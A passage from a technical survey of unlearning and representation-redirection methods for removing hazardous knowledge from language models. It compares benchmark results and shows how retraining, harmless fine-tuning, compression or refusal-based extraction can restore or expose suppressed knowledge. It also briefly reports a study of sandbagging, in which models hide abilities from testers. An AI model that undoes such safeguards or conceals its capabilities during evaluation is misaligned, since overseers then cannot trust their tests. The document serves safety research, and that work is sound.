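Here η is the variance of the disturbance the term causes, ν is the variance of the added noise, and s measures how much more sensitive the model is when the term is present. If η = ν and s = 1, the probability is 35%. Quadrupling ν raises it to 42%. It cannot exceed 50%, so the paper's claim that the protection holds "with high probability" is too strong. But the formula covers only complete protection, and a smaller increase in error would also be useful. In the experiments, too much noise lowered accuracy again.

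The main test inserts one term into multiple-choice questions, which is very unlike ordinary conversation. The noise also has a drawback, since models trained with it relearned the forgotten knowledge faster.

### One concept with two uses

Making a model less sensitive to individual words does not help it separate harmful requests from harmless ones about the same concept. WMDP and MMLU are weak tests of this because they do not pair harmful and harmless questions. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,583 such pairs covering 68 concepts, including encryption and social engineering (manipulating people into revealing information or granting access).

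They started with a collection of harmful requests and unsafe answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each request with a concept that also has legitimate uses, then wrote a harmless request about that concept and an answer of similar length. Two graduate students supervised the process.

Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves of the pairs and then applied four unlearning methods, with the harmful half as the forget set and the harmless half as the retain set. Another language model scored answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and answers to harmless requests for helpfulness. They define contextual separation as the help score minus the harm score. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

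| Model | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU separated harmful from useful knowledge better than the other three unlearning methods, but achieved only half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful answers. Refusal training also separated them better than RMU did. The comparison favours both alternatives because neither model had ever learned the harmful answers. Kale and Harris did not test whether the refusal-trained model still had harmful abilities.

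How well harmful knowledge could be separated from useful knowledge depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. In Qwen-2.5-3B, all four methods did badly on robotics and surveillance. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the methods in Qwen but among the three worst for all four in Llama. A developer therefore needs to check each concept again for each model.

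ConceptGuard leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it does not directly test whether a model can keep its knowledge of medical biology while losing the knowledge needed for a weapon. Different models wrote the harmful and harmless answers, so a method might separate them partly by writing style.

### Moving some dimensions more than others

RMU pushes every dimension of a harmful representation towards its target, including those that harmless texts rely on. The method in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, called SRMU, pushes hardest on the dimensions that are most active for harmful text. It builds its target in three steps:

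1. Average the forget-set representations and the retain-set representations at the chosen layer.
2. For each dimension, divide the forget-set average by the retain-set average, add 1 and take the logarithm. Divide all the results by the largest one, so that importance runs from 0 to 1.
3. Give each dimension a random sign, plus or minus, and multiply it by the importance and a chosen number c.

Suppose the forget-set average is (4, 2, 1) and the retain-set average is (1, 2, 4). The logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22, so the importances are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. With c = 10 and the signs plus, minus, plus, the target is (10, −4.3, 1.4).

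This still affects the other dimensions, because a dimension with no importance has a target of zero, whatever its old value was. The pull toward zero seems weak, since Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell by less than one point when the researchers set the whole target to zero. This result also suggests that RMU-style training needs a long target vector, and that pulling all representations to one point is not enough, though the training may have failed to bring them close to zero.

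SRMU matters most when the retain set resembles the forget set. The researchers compared a retain set of Wikipedia text with one of harmless biology and computing texts. In the latter, 20.8% of the individual words in the biology texts and 27.5% of those in the computing texts overlapped with the forget set.

| Method | WMDP, Wikipedia retain set | MMLU, Wikipedia retain set | WMDP, same-subject retain set | MMLU, same-subject retain set |
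|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia text, SRMU was only slightly better than RMU. With same-subject texts, SRMU removed a little over half of the model's advantage over guessing on WMDP, while RMU removed a third. Both methods still lowered MMLU scores by about six points or more, so SRMU reduces the conflict between forgetting and retaining but doesn't resolve it.

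Most of the benefit seems to come from the importance scores. Without them, MMLU fell to 51.7% even with the Wikipedia retain set. Replacing the random signs with the kind of random vector RMU uses changed both scores by less than half a point. All these results come from one model, Zephyr-7B.

### Matched questions as controls

Averaging over whole collections of text can conflate harmful knowledge with its general topic. If the forget set is about viruses and the retain set is about everything else, the difference between their averages mostly reflects virology. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) instead pairs hazardous WMDP questions with harmless versions that keep the topic, structure and approximate length. The difference between the representations in each pair should then be closer to the hazard itself.

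The LOCUS method first looks for the parts of the model that most affect its answers to hazardous questions. It runs the model on a hazardous question but replaces the representation at one part with the one from the harmless version of the question, then measures how far the correct answer's lead over the wrong answers falls. It also makes the reverse swap and measures how far the lead rises. The part's score is the sum of the two changes, so a fall from 4 to 1 and a rise from 0 to 2 give a score of 3 + 2 = 5. LOCUS keeps the top-scoring fifth of the layers, then the top fifth of the attention and MLP blocks within them, and then the top fifth of the matrices within those.

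Next, LOCUS subtracts the paired representations from each other and finds the few directions that account for most of the differences. It also finds the main directions for harmless text and removes any overlap with them from the first set. If the harmful direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the useful one is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. LOCUS weakens the matrix's response to the remaining direction, then trains a small selection of weights for 100 steps while avoiding changes that would affect harmless text.

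LOCUS suppresses a direction without specifying a new state for the representation, so it is not strictly redirection. But a redirection method could use the same matched pairs to determine where to intervene.

Das and Roy measured how much the harmful and useful directions overlap on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the harmful directions lie entirely among the useful ones). The two directions in the example score 0.36. The real models scored between about 0.19 and 0.32, which means much of the harmful structure was separable, but not all of it.

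In Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on general tests. A method that intervened on representations without LOCUS's localisation lowered the score to 42.9% and kept 94.0% of performance. Gradient ascent lowered the score nearly as much as LOCUS but kept only 87.4%. The step in LOCUS that avoids useful directions contributed little by itself, raising retained performance from 94.8% to 95.7% at a WMDP score of about 43%.

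These scores are not directly comparable with those for RMU. LOCUS used most of the WMDP questions to find and remove the knowledge and kept a fifth for the final test. RMU trains on documents and does not use the questions. Das and Roy also found that LOCUS delayed the return of the knowledge under further training but did not prevent it.

### One layer or many

The swaps also show that the knowledge is spread across many components. The top 20% accounted for about 58% of the measured effect in Qwen3-8B and about 47% in Phi-4-mini, and the rest came from many components with small individual effects. Editing 1% of Qwen's weights lowered its WMDP score to 41.2%. Editing 5% lowered it only a little further, to 38.8%, while retained performance fell from 96.1% to 91.8%.

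Das and Roy found that editing components chosen through the swaps worked better than editing the same number chosen at random, but the advantage shrank as they edited more components. This may partly explain why Ren and colleagues reported in their survey that randomly chosen regions worked just as well, because a large enough random region will include some of the components that matter.

RMU and LUNAR use one fixed layer, which cannot suit every question. Kim and colleagues designed TULIP to choose a layer for each token of each answer:

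1. Take the representation at every layer and convert it directly into token scores, as if no layers remained. Researchers call this the logit lens.
2. Find the earliest layer from which the correct token ranks first and stays first.
3. Train the representation at that layer to be at right angles to the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score the correct token. A retain term holds retain-set representations in place at every layer.

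Suppose the correct token ranks 40th, 1st, 3rd, 2nd, 1st and 1st at successive layers of a six-layer model. TULIP chooses layer 5 rather than layer 2, because the token loses first place at layer 3. Acting earlier worked less well in the experiments, and Kim and colleagues suggest that later layers can still recover the answer. Acting later also worked less well, because it changes layers that the model needs to turn any answer into words.

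The table shows forget quality on TOFU for Llama-3.1-8B, where a higher score means closer to the retrained model.

| Share of authors to forget | RMU | LUNAR | TULIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

TULIP differs from the other two in both its loss and its choice of layers, so Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately. TULIP's loss did worse at any single fixed layer than with a layer chosen for each token. In one run with 5% of the authors, giving RMU the same choice of layers raised its forget quality from 0.09 to 0.39, compared with 0.997 for TULIP, so the loss matters too.

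TULIP's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. In the test of forgetting 10% of the authors on Llama-3.2-3B, LUNAR scored 0.37 and TULIP only 0.16. TULIP's forget quality on the larger model also fell from 0.89 to 0.30 after compression to 4-bit weights.

TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.7% to 37.0% with a retain set on the same subject, compared with 45.2% for RMU. MMLU accuracy fell by about six points. SRMU reached 38.3% on the same questions with a similar retain set and a similar loss on MMLU. These two very different methods lowered accuracy to about the same level, perhaps because the harmful and harmless biology that remained was too closely connected to separate.

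Like the retrained model it imitates, TULIP can confidently make up an answer. When asked for the name of a fictional geology author born in Karachi, both gave the same false name. LUNAR replied that the name was not provided, while RMU gave the correct name.

### Knowledge and toxic style

Some harmful output, such as abuse, comes from how a model writes rather than from specialist knowledge, so there may be no fact whose representation a developer could redirect. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested whether one type of loss works for both dangerous knowledge and toxic language.

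For harmful knowledge, the method was a modified version of RMU that matched the target's direction but ignored its length. Training adjusted the balance between forgetting and retaining. The same loss reduced toxicity by only 2–3% when applied to toxic text, while a different loss reduced it by 6–24%, depending on the model. This second loss used probes trained at each of nine layers to distinguish toxic from ordinary text. It trained the model to make its representations of toxic text perpendicular to each probe's direction.

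The method uses a separate direction for each layer because the direction for toxicity changes across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Changing one or two layers usually left toxicity near its original level, while changing three or more reduced it more on average.

Atil and colleagues also multiplied forgetting by retained general knowledge to give a combined score from 0 to 1. On toxicity, their method raised the score from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models. Their knowledge method raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.43, slightly above RMU's 0.40. But it scored 0 on Llama-3.1-8B, presumably because the model's general knowledge had fallen to chance.

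These results are good evidence that an RMU-style loss does not transfer to toxicity, but they don't establish why, because the toxicity method changes the direction, the number of layers and the tokens it acts on all at once. Atil and colleagues also did not test the toxicity method on dangerous knowledge. TULIP's results suggest that changing several layers can help with knowledge too, so the number of layers may not be what separates the two problems.

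Circuit breakers apply one loss to many kinds of harmful answers, but their protection depends on which harms the training examples cover. A developer concerned about both pathogens and abuse should probably test the protection against each separately.

### Model size, cost and repeated requests

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Kale and Harris tested one with 32 billion, and the original RMU experiments included Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Separation may be easier in larger models. With Qwen-2.5, RMU's separation score on ConceptGuard was 0.26 at 3 billion parameters, 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion. Some of this increase reflects the better starting models, whose scores before any fine-tuning rose from 0.22 to 0.38. Another method, SimNPO, did not improve between 7 and 32 billion parameters, scoring 0.41 at both sizes.

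A single training run takes little compute at these sizes. Each of Atil and colleagues' runs took about an hour on up to four graphics processors, and SRMU needs only 150 updates with four examples in each batch. Das and Roy report that LOCUS takes about one thirty-fourth as long as full-parameter retraining, which presumably means fine-tuning every weight rather than repeating the model's original training. Finding good settings requires further runs. For SRMU, it meant trying values of c from 1 to 170 in steps of 10, and a developer would have to test the model's behaviour after each run.

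The need to redirect more knowledge later is harder to plan for. When LUNAR made models forget just one more contract, most of them also lost some knowledge they should have kept. Huu-Tien and colleagues also cite evidence that knowledge unlearned in earlier rounds can resurface after later ones. A public service might need many more rounds, on subjects much broader than a contract.

Researchers have released redirected models, including versions of Llama-3 and Mistral trained with circuit breakers. Experiments on open models cannot show whether any company uses redirection in a commercial product, and a company could do so without announcing it.

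## Whether redirected knowledge comes back

RMU, circuit breakers and LUNAR can all leave dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so a later change to the model might let that knowledge reach the output again. People often make such changes for unrelated reasons. A company may fine-tune a model on questions about its own products, and developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run. Someone may also retrain the model to recover the knowledge.

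### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

One test of persistence is to retrain the redirected model on the forget set and measure how quickly the answers return. The result is hard to interpret because a model that had lost the answers would also relearn them, and nobody knows how many examples it should need.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by splitting the forget set. Their test has four steps:

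1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Train the resulting model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

Suppose the forget set includes the year of the first Moon landing (1969) and the year the World Health Organization was founded (1948). Retraining the model on the Moon landing date gives it no information about the WHO. If the model can then also give the WHO's founding year, that knowledge must have stayed in the weights. Retraining recovers it because the unlearning method suppressed both facts together, so undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other.

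Under the test's definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if the final weights would not differ in any predictable way had the fact been different, for example if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the weights and the right answer must be zero. A high score on the held-back facts shows that the mutual information is above zero, so the facts have not been removed.

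Deeb and Roger checked the test in two ways. First, they made up names and birth years, retrained a model that had never seen them on some of these facts, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the training facts revealed little about the others. Second, they built a model in which the knowledge certainly remained, by training only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays and then only the second half to hide them. Hiding the birthdays cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

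### What came back in 2024

Fine-tuning on the forget set can undo RMU, and *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* found that fine-tuning on harmless text can too. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Very brief fine-tuning on harmless text raised it to 61.6%, while MMLU accuracy changed by less than two points. The same fine-tuning raised biology accuracy to 57.0% in a model given refusal-style preference training and to 52.7% in one treated with NPO. Redirection to a random target was therefore no harder to undo than ordinary safety training. RMU was designed for attackers who could only send prompts, whereas this test assumed access to the weights.

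Deeb and Roger used their split test to evaluate three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They retrained the model on 628 questions, then tested it on 157. They unlearned the facts as plain text but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed by disrupting a single format.

Their main measure is the recovery rate, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If these are 63% and 70%, the recovery rate is 90%. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method that left accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept within 5% of its old level. The measure slightly overstates recovery because random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies in the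 example lowers the rate to 38/45, or 84%.

Deeb and Roger used RMU to make a model unlearn historical dates, strengthening the unlearning until the model's accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%. Retraining still restored most of the forgotten dates.

The results were different when the model had learned invented birthdays through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, not much better than guessing, but it was still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. If so, tests such as TOFU and PISTOL can make a method's effects look more lasting than they would be on dangerous knowledge from a model's original training.

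A model can pass the split test and still contain the knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it does not suit skills such as writing code, which nobody can divide into independent parts. Deeb and Roger had to remove skill-based questions from WMDP before they could use it. Much of the danger in harmful knowledge comes from practical skills of this kind.

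### Why retraining works so quickly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of representations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For the forget set, a few dominant directions accounted for nearly all the variation, with the rest spread across thousands of minor directions.

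Xiao and colleagues then tracked the representations through unlearning and retraining. Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and a method resembling circuit breakers all moved the representations mostly along the dominant directions, and retraining reversed those changes first. The researchers measured recovery along a direction by dividing the distance that retraining moved a representation back by the distance that unlearning had moved it away. If a representation's value along one direction goes from 10 to 2 during unlearning and back to 9.6 during retraining, the share recovered is 7.6/8, or 95%. Along the dominant directions, the share was often above 90%.

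Dominant directions probably carry what texts on a subject have in common, such as being about computer security, while minor directions carry the details of individual texts. Retraining on any text about the subject can therefore restore the common part. Unlearning barely changed the details, so the later layers can use them again once the common part is restored. This would explain why retraining on some facts brings back others.

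Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share recovered:

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c·s·T)

Here s is the variance along the direction, T is the amount of retraining, and c is a constant that depends on how the training works. If cT = 0.5, the share for a dominant direction with s = 10 is 1 − exp(−5), or 99%. For a minor direction with s = 0.1, it is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 5%. The minor direction would need 100 times as much retraining to reach 99%.

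The formula assumes that the model's representations change linearly with its weights, which is reasonable only for small updates. It also assumes that the retraining texts resemble the forget set.

A second argument suggests that minor directions may be hard to restore even with a lot of retraining. Each training step averages the updates from a batch of B examples. If ρ is the share of the variation along a direction that texts on the same topic have in common, the useful part of the average exceeds the noise by a factor of about

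√(B·ρ/(1 − ρ))

With 16 examples, ρ = 0.9 gives a factor of 12, and ρ = 0.01 gives 0.4. Updates along a dominant direction therefore add up, while those along a minor direction mostly cancel. Xiao and colleagues conclude that no amount of training on related texts can reliably restore the minor directions. This claim is stronger than the formula supports, because a larger batch increases the factor unless ρ is exactly zero.

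### Redirecting along the minor directions

If changes along minor directions last longer, a developer should make the changes there. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method from Xiao and colleagues, removes the dominant directions from each representation before computing the loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h·vₖ)vₖ

where the vₖ are the directions to remove, each scaled to length 1. If h = (10, 1) and the dominant direction is (1, 0), then P(h) = (0, 1). The loss now depends only on the second number, so training has no reason to change the first. The researchers removed 32 directions for cybersecurity and 8 for biology, out of 4,096. They counted the average representation as one of them, since it too reflects what the texts share.

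Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025, modifies the gradient instead. For a single token, the training update to a matrix is the output gradient g (how the loss changes with the matrix's output) multiplied by the input a. CIR removes the dominant directions from both before multiplying them.

Suppose the input is a = (10, 1), the gradient is g = (4, 2), and the dominant direction is (1, 0) for both. The ordinary update has the rows (40, 4) and (20, 2). CIR first removes the dominant direction, which leaves (0, 1) for the input and (0, 2) for the gradient, so its update has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). A harmless text with the input (9, 0) shares only the dominant direction. With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary update changes the matrix's output for this text by 3.6 and 1.8, while CIR's update doesn't change it. CIR should therefore help with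 selectivity as well as persistence. However, each step also changes the forget-set output much less, so training may need more steps.

The table shows results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. "MLP Breaking" trains the outputs of MLP blocks to be at right angles to their original values, much as circuit breakers do with whole representations. The scores are the average probability the model assigned to the right answer. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP and 65.1% on MMLU.

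| Method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

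Retraining reversed about nine tenths of RMU's effect. When MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU were used together, retraining reversed less than a fifth of the effect, raising the biology score only from 22.8% to 26.4%. The model also kept almost all its general knowledge with this combination.

Most of the improvement over MLP Breaking alone comes from CIR. MCU by itself barely helped, which fits poorly with the theory. MCU probably helped little because it controls only what the loss measures, while CIR filters the weight updates themselves. Updates that reduce MCU's loss can still shift the dominant directions, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nothing strictly prevents this.

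A control experiment supports the theory better, because it shows that it matters which directions the loss ignores. The researchers kept CIR but replaced the 32 dominant directions in MCU with 32 random ones or with 32 from further down the list. With either replacement, the score after retraining was about 37%, the same as without MCU, compared with 31.6% for the dominant directions.

Adding sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to CIR worked better than adding MCU on the cybersecurity questions. SAM is a training method that favours weights whose loss changes little when the weights shift slightly. With MLP Breaking, CIR and SAM, the cybersecurity score rose only from 26.2% to 28.5%. MCU did better than SAM on biology and historical dates. These differences may be partly due to chance, since the final cybersecurity test used only about 41 questions, a fifth of the full set of 203.

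In two other models, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR also lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining, from 41.7% to 36.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 30.3% to 24.3% on Gemma2-9B. Xiao and colleagues tested only retraining and attempts to restore the original representations, not harmful prompts or compression.

### Compression

Developers usually compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values within each group of weights, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.0100 and 0.0108. A weight of 0.0101 becomes 0.0100. If unlearning had changed that weight to 0.010102, it would still round to 0.0100, and compression would undo the change. If unlearning had changed it to 0.0106, it would round to 0.0108, and the change would survive.

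Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how large a change each weight can undergo before the model loses too much of what it should keep:

typical change per weight ≤ √(2ε/(n·F))

Here n is the number of weights trained, ε is the permitted increase in the loss on the retain set, and F measures how sensitive that loss is to an average weight. With ε = 0.02 and F = 1, training all 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B allows a change of about 0.0000022 per weight. The smallest gap between neighbouring 4-bit values is about 0.00084, or 380 times as large. Only a method that trained fewer than about 57,000 weights could change each one by that much without exceeding the permitted increase in loss.

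LUNAR changes far fewer weights than most methods but changes them heavily, so Shen and colleagues expected it to survive compression. They used the PISTOL contracts to test a version that alters several layers. Compression to 8 bits had no effect. After compression to 4 bits, forget-ROUGE rose from 0.007 to 0.167 in Llama2-7B, stayed at 0.060 in Gemma-7B, and fell from 0.012 to 0.000 in Qwen2-7B. The highest of these scores is about half the 0.341 that a retrained Llama2-7B reached by guessing.

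Sadhu and colleagues tested LUNAR on dangerous knowledge instead. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Before unlearning, the model scored 76.3% on those questions and 60.3% on MMLU.

| Method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after compression | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| LUNAR | 62.1 | 63.8 | 57.1 |
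| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

LUNAR did not suppress much of the model's knowledge, leaving it with nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Compression brought back little of what had been suppressed. LUNAR did much worse here than on contracts, perhaps because this subject is so much broader.

Rounding also cannot fully explain the results. If compression erased every small change, the model trained with gradient ascent would have returned to about 76%, but it recovered only 5 of the 50 points it had lost. Even a tiny change pushes some weights past the midpoint between two rounded values, and across billions of weights these shifts may preserve much of the effect.

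MANSU, the method from Sadhu and colleagues, finds the ten MLP blocks that most affect the model's answers to hazardous questions and trains only those, avoiding the weights that matter most for retained text. It then enlarges every change that is too small to survive rounding. Compression lowered the hazardous score by 4.0 points with this step and by only 0.8 points without it. MANSU is designed to dismantle knowledge rather than redirect it, but a redirection method could enlarge its changes in the same way.

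The study also examines whether unlearning changed the parts of the model that produce the hazardous answers. It scores how much each connection among those parts contributes to the answers before and after unlearning. Circuit attribution divergence is the total change in these scores divided by their original total, so it is 0 if nothing has changed. If the scores of three connections go from 4, 3 and 1 to 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is (3 + 2.5 + 0.5)/8, or 0.75. The divergence can exceed 1 when contributions change sign.

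LUNAR's divergence was only 0.03 to 0.05 across four datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, while MANSU's was above 1. The mechanism that retrieves the knowledge therefore seems almost intact after LUNAR, which is expected of a method that changes where a representation leads. However, a high divergence does not prove careful removal. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, reached 1.43 on biology but reduced MMLU accuracy to 29.5%, so its high divergence partly reflects general damage.

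### Attacks that fail and attacks nobody has tried

Shen and colleagues also tested LUNAR against reworded questions and two attacks that use knowledge of which layers it altered. Forget-ROUGE stayed at or below 0.167 in all their tests, including compression, and they describe LUNAR as robust. But an independent audit in 2026 recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge from a LUNAR model. A method's designers can test only the attacks they think of. LUNAR's tests also used facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found can make forgetting seem more lasting than it is.

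Circuit breakers, by contrast, can make redirected knowledge hard to recover. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied sandbagging, where a model hides an ability during a test. They found that models with rerouted representations largely resisted the interventions they tried, including fine-tuning, although the capability was still there. Redirection can therefore withstand particular changes without removing anything, so a tester who fails to recover an ability cannot conclude that the model has lost it.

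### Who might bring the knowledge back

How much persistence matters depends on what access people have to the model. Someone using a hosted model can send prompts and read the answers but can't retrain or compress the model, so harmful prompts and repeated sampling are greater risks than relearning. The developer's own changes still matter, because the developer may compress the model after testing it. Developers should test the version they deploy.

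Redirection can also create a privacy risk that ordinary tests miss. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) found that the refusals of models treated with DPO, NPO or LUNAR can reveal which prompts the developer targeted, even when the answers stay hidden and someone sees only the model's text. This matters most when the question itself is sensitive. If a model refuses to discuss a particular patient's psychiatric treatment but answers other questions about that patient, the refusal suggests that the treatment took place. Knowing that a developer has blocked a subject such as toxin production gives away much less.

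A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model has more power to restore the knowledge, but never receives the weights, and the developer can inspect the training examples first. Screening them for dangerous content is not enough, because fine-tuning on harmless text also restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, so a customer could undo a redirection by accident. The developer could guard against this by rerunning the forget-set tests after each fine-tuning job and refusing to serve a model that fails. Methods such as CIR should be useful here because they make accidental recovery less likely and the developer keeps control of the final model.

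Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model, compress it or alter its representations, and the developer can't check the result or withdraw the model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 25.9% to between 60% and 65% for RMU under most settings, and from 25.1% to about the same level for circuit breakers. Methods designed to resist retraining also failed under most settings.

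Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental retraining from retraining by a determined attacker, and their defence works mainly against the accidental kind. The defence enlarges some directions in a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model answers as before, but its loss becomes more sharply curved, so training has to take smaller steps. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the steps needed by the best standard method grow with the square root of the curvature, so making the loss 100 times as curved would make retraining take about 10 times as many steps.

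They also prove that an attacker who knows enough about a defence can restore fast training, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that only slow training down, including their own. It is unclear whether the result also applies to CIR and MCU, which work differently. But the formula from Xiao and colleagues also describes slower recovery, so someone with the weights might still recover the knowledge with enough retraining.

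## The case for redirecting over removing, and the case against

Developers struggle to remove knowledge from a trained model or confirm that it is gone, and their attempts damage related useful knowledge. Even if removal succeeds, the model may infer the missing facts from what remains or read them in the prompt. Redirection changes how the model handles a subject, wherever the facts come from, so it could work in cases where removal does not. However, retraining can bring back most redirected knowledge, which is an argument for removal.

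### Removing knowledge and never teaching it

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier studies that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. It is also hard to confirm that the capability is gone, since a model can pass Deeb and Roger's split test and still contain the facts. But redirection is similarly hard to verify, because nobody can check every request that might get past it. Supporters of redirection can reply that the knowledge only has to stay out of users' reach. That standard is reasonable for a hosted model, but not for one with public weights.

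A developer can avoid having to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by leaving dangerous documents out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had another model pick out 6,178 technical terms from papers on biological threats. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, or about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final stage with more scientific text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of those it flagged were about something else. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final stage.

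The unfiltered model answered 52.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly and the strongly filtered model 39.9%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so this gap may understate the effect of filtering. Three other models all answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the answer options. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered one 34.7%. When the models rated each answer separately, without seeing the other options, the filtered model did no better than chance. The unfiltered model was itself weak, so there was little room for a larger difference.

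A model that knew no virology but could still compare the answer options would probably score well above 25%, so RMU's biology scores of just under 30% are even weaker evidence of ignorance than they first seemed.

### How much retraining it takes to fill the gap

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on up to 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards had. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly removed the protection that circuit breakers provided.

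Filtering had a smaller advantage in other comparisons. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, withholding medicine but keeping biology. They compared discarding whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens inside them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) withheld biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Rosati and colleagues retrained one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models until it scored 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows how much more retraining the filtered models needed than models protected by redirection.

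| Source | Filter | Compared with | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Whole documents | Circuit breakers | More than 10 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | Whole articles | RMU | 6.5 times |
| Rosati and colleagues | Whole documents | RMU and circuit breakers | About 5.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Whole documents | RMU | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Single tokens | RMU | 13 times |

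The figure from Rosati and colleagues is for the fastest training setting they tried, in which the filtered model passed 60% after about 126 steps. In a slower setting, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while the redirected models passed 60% within about 30 steps. Their filtered model ended up well above 52.8%, the unfiltered model's score before any retraining, so the retraining must have taught it new biology or better ways of picking an answer.

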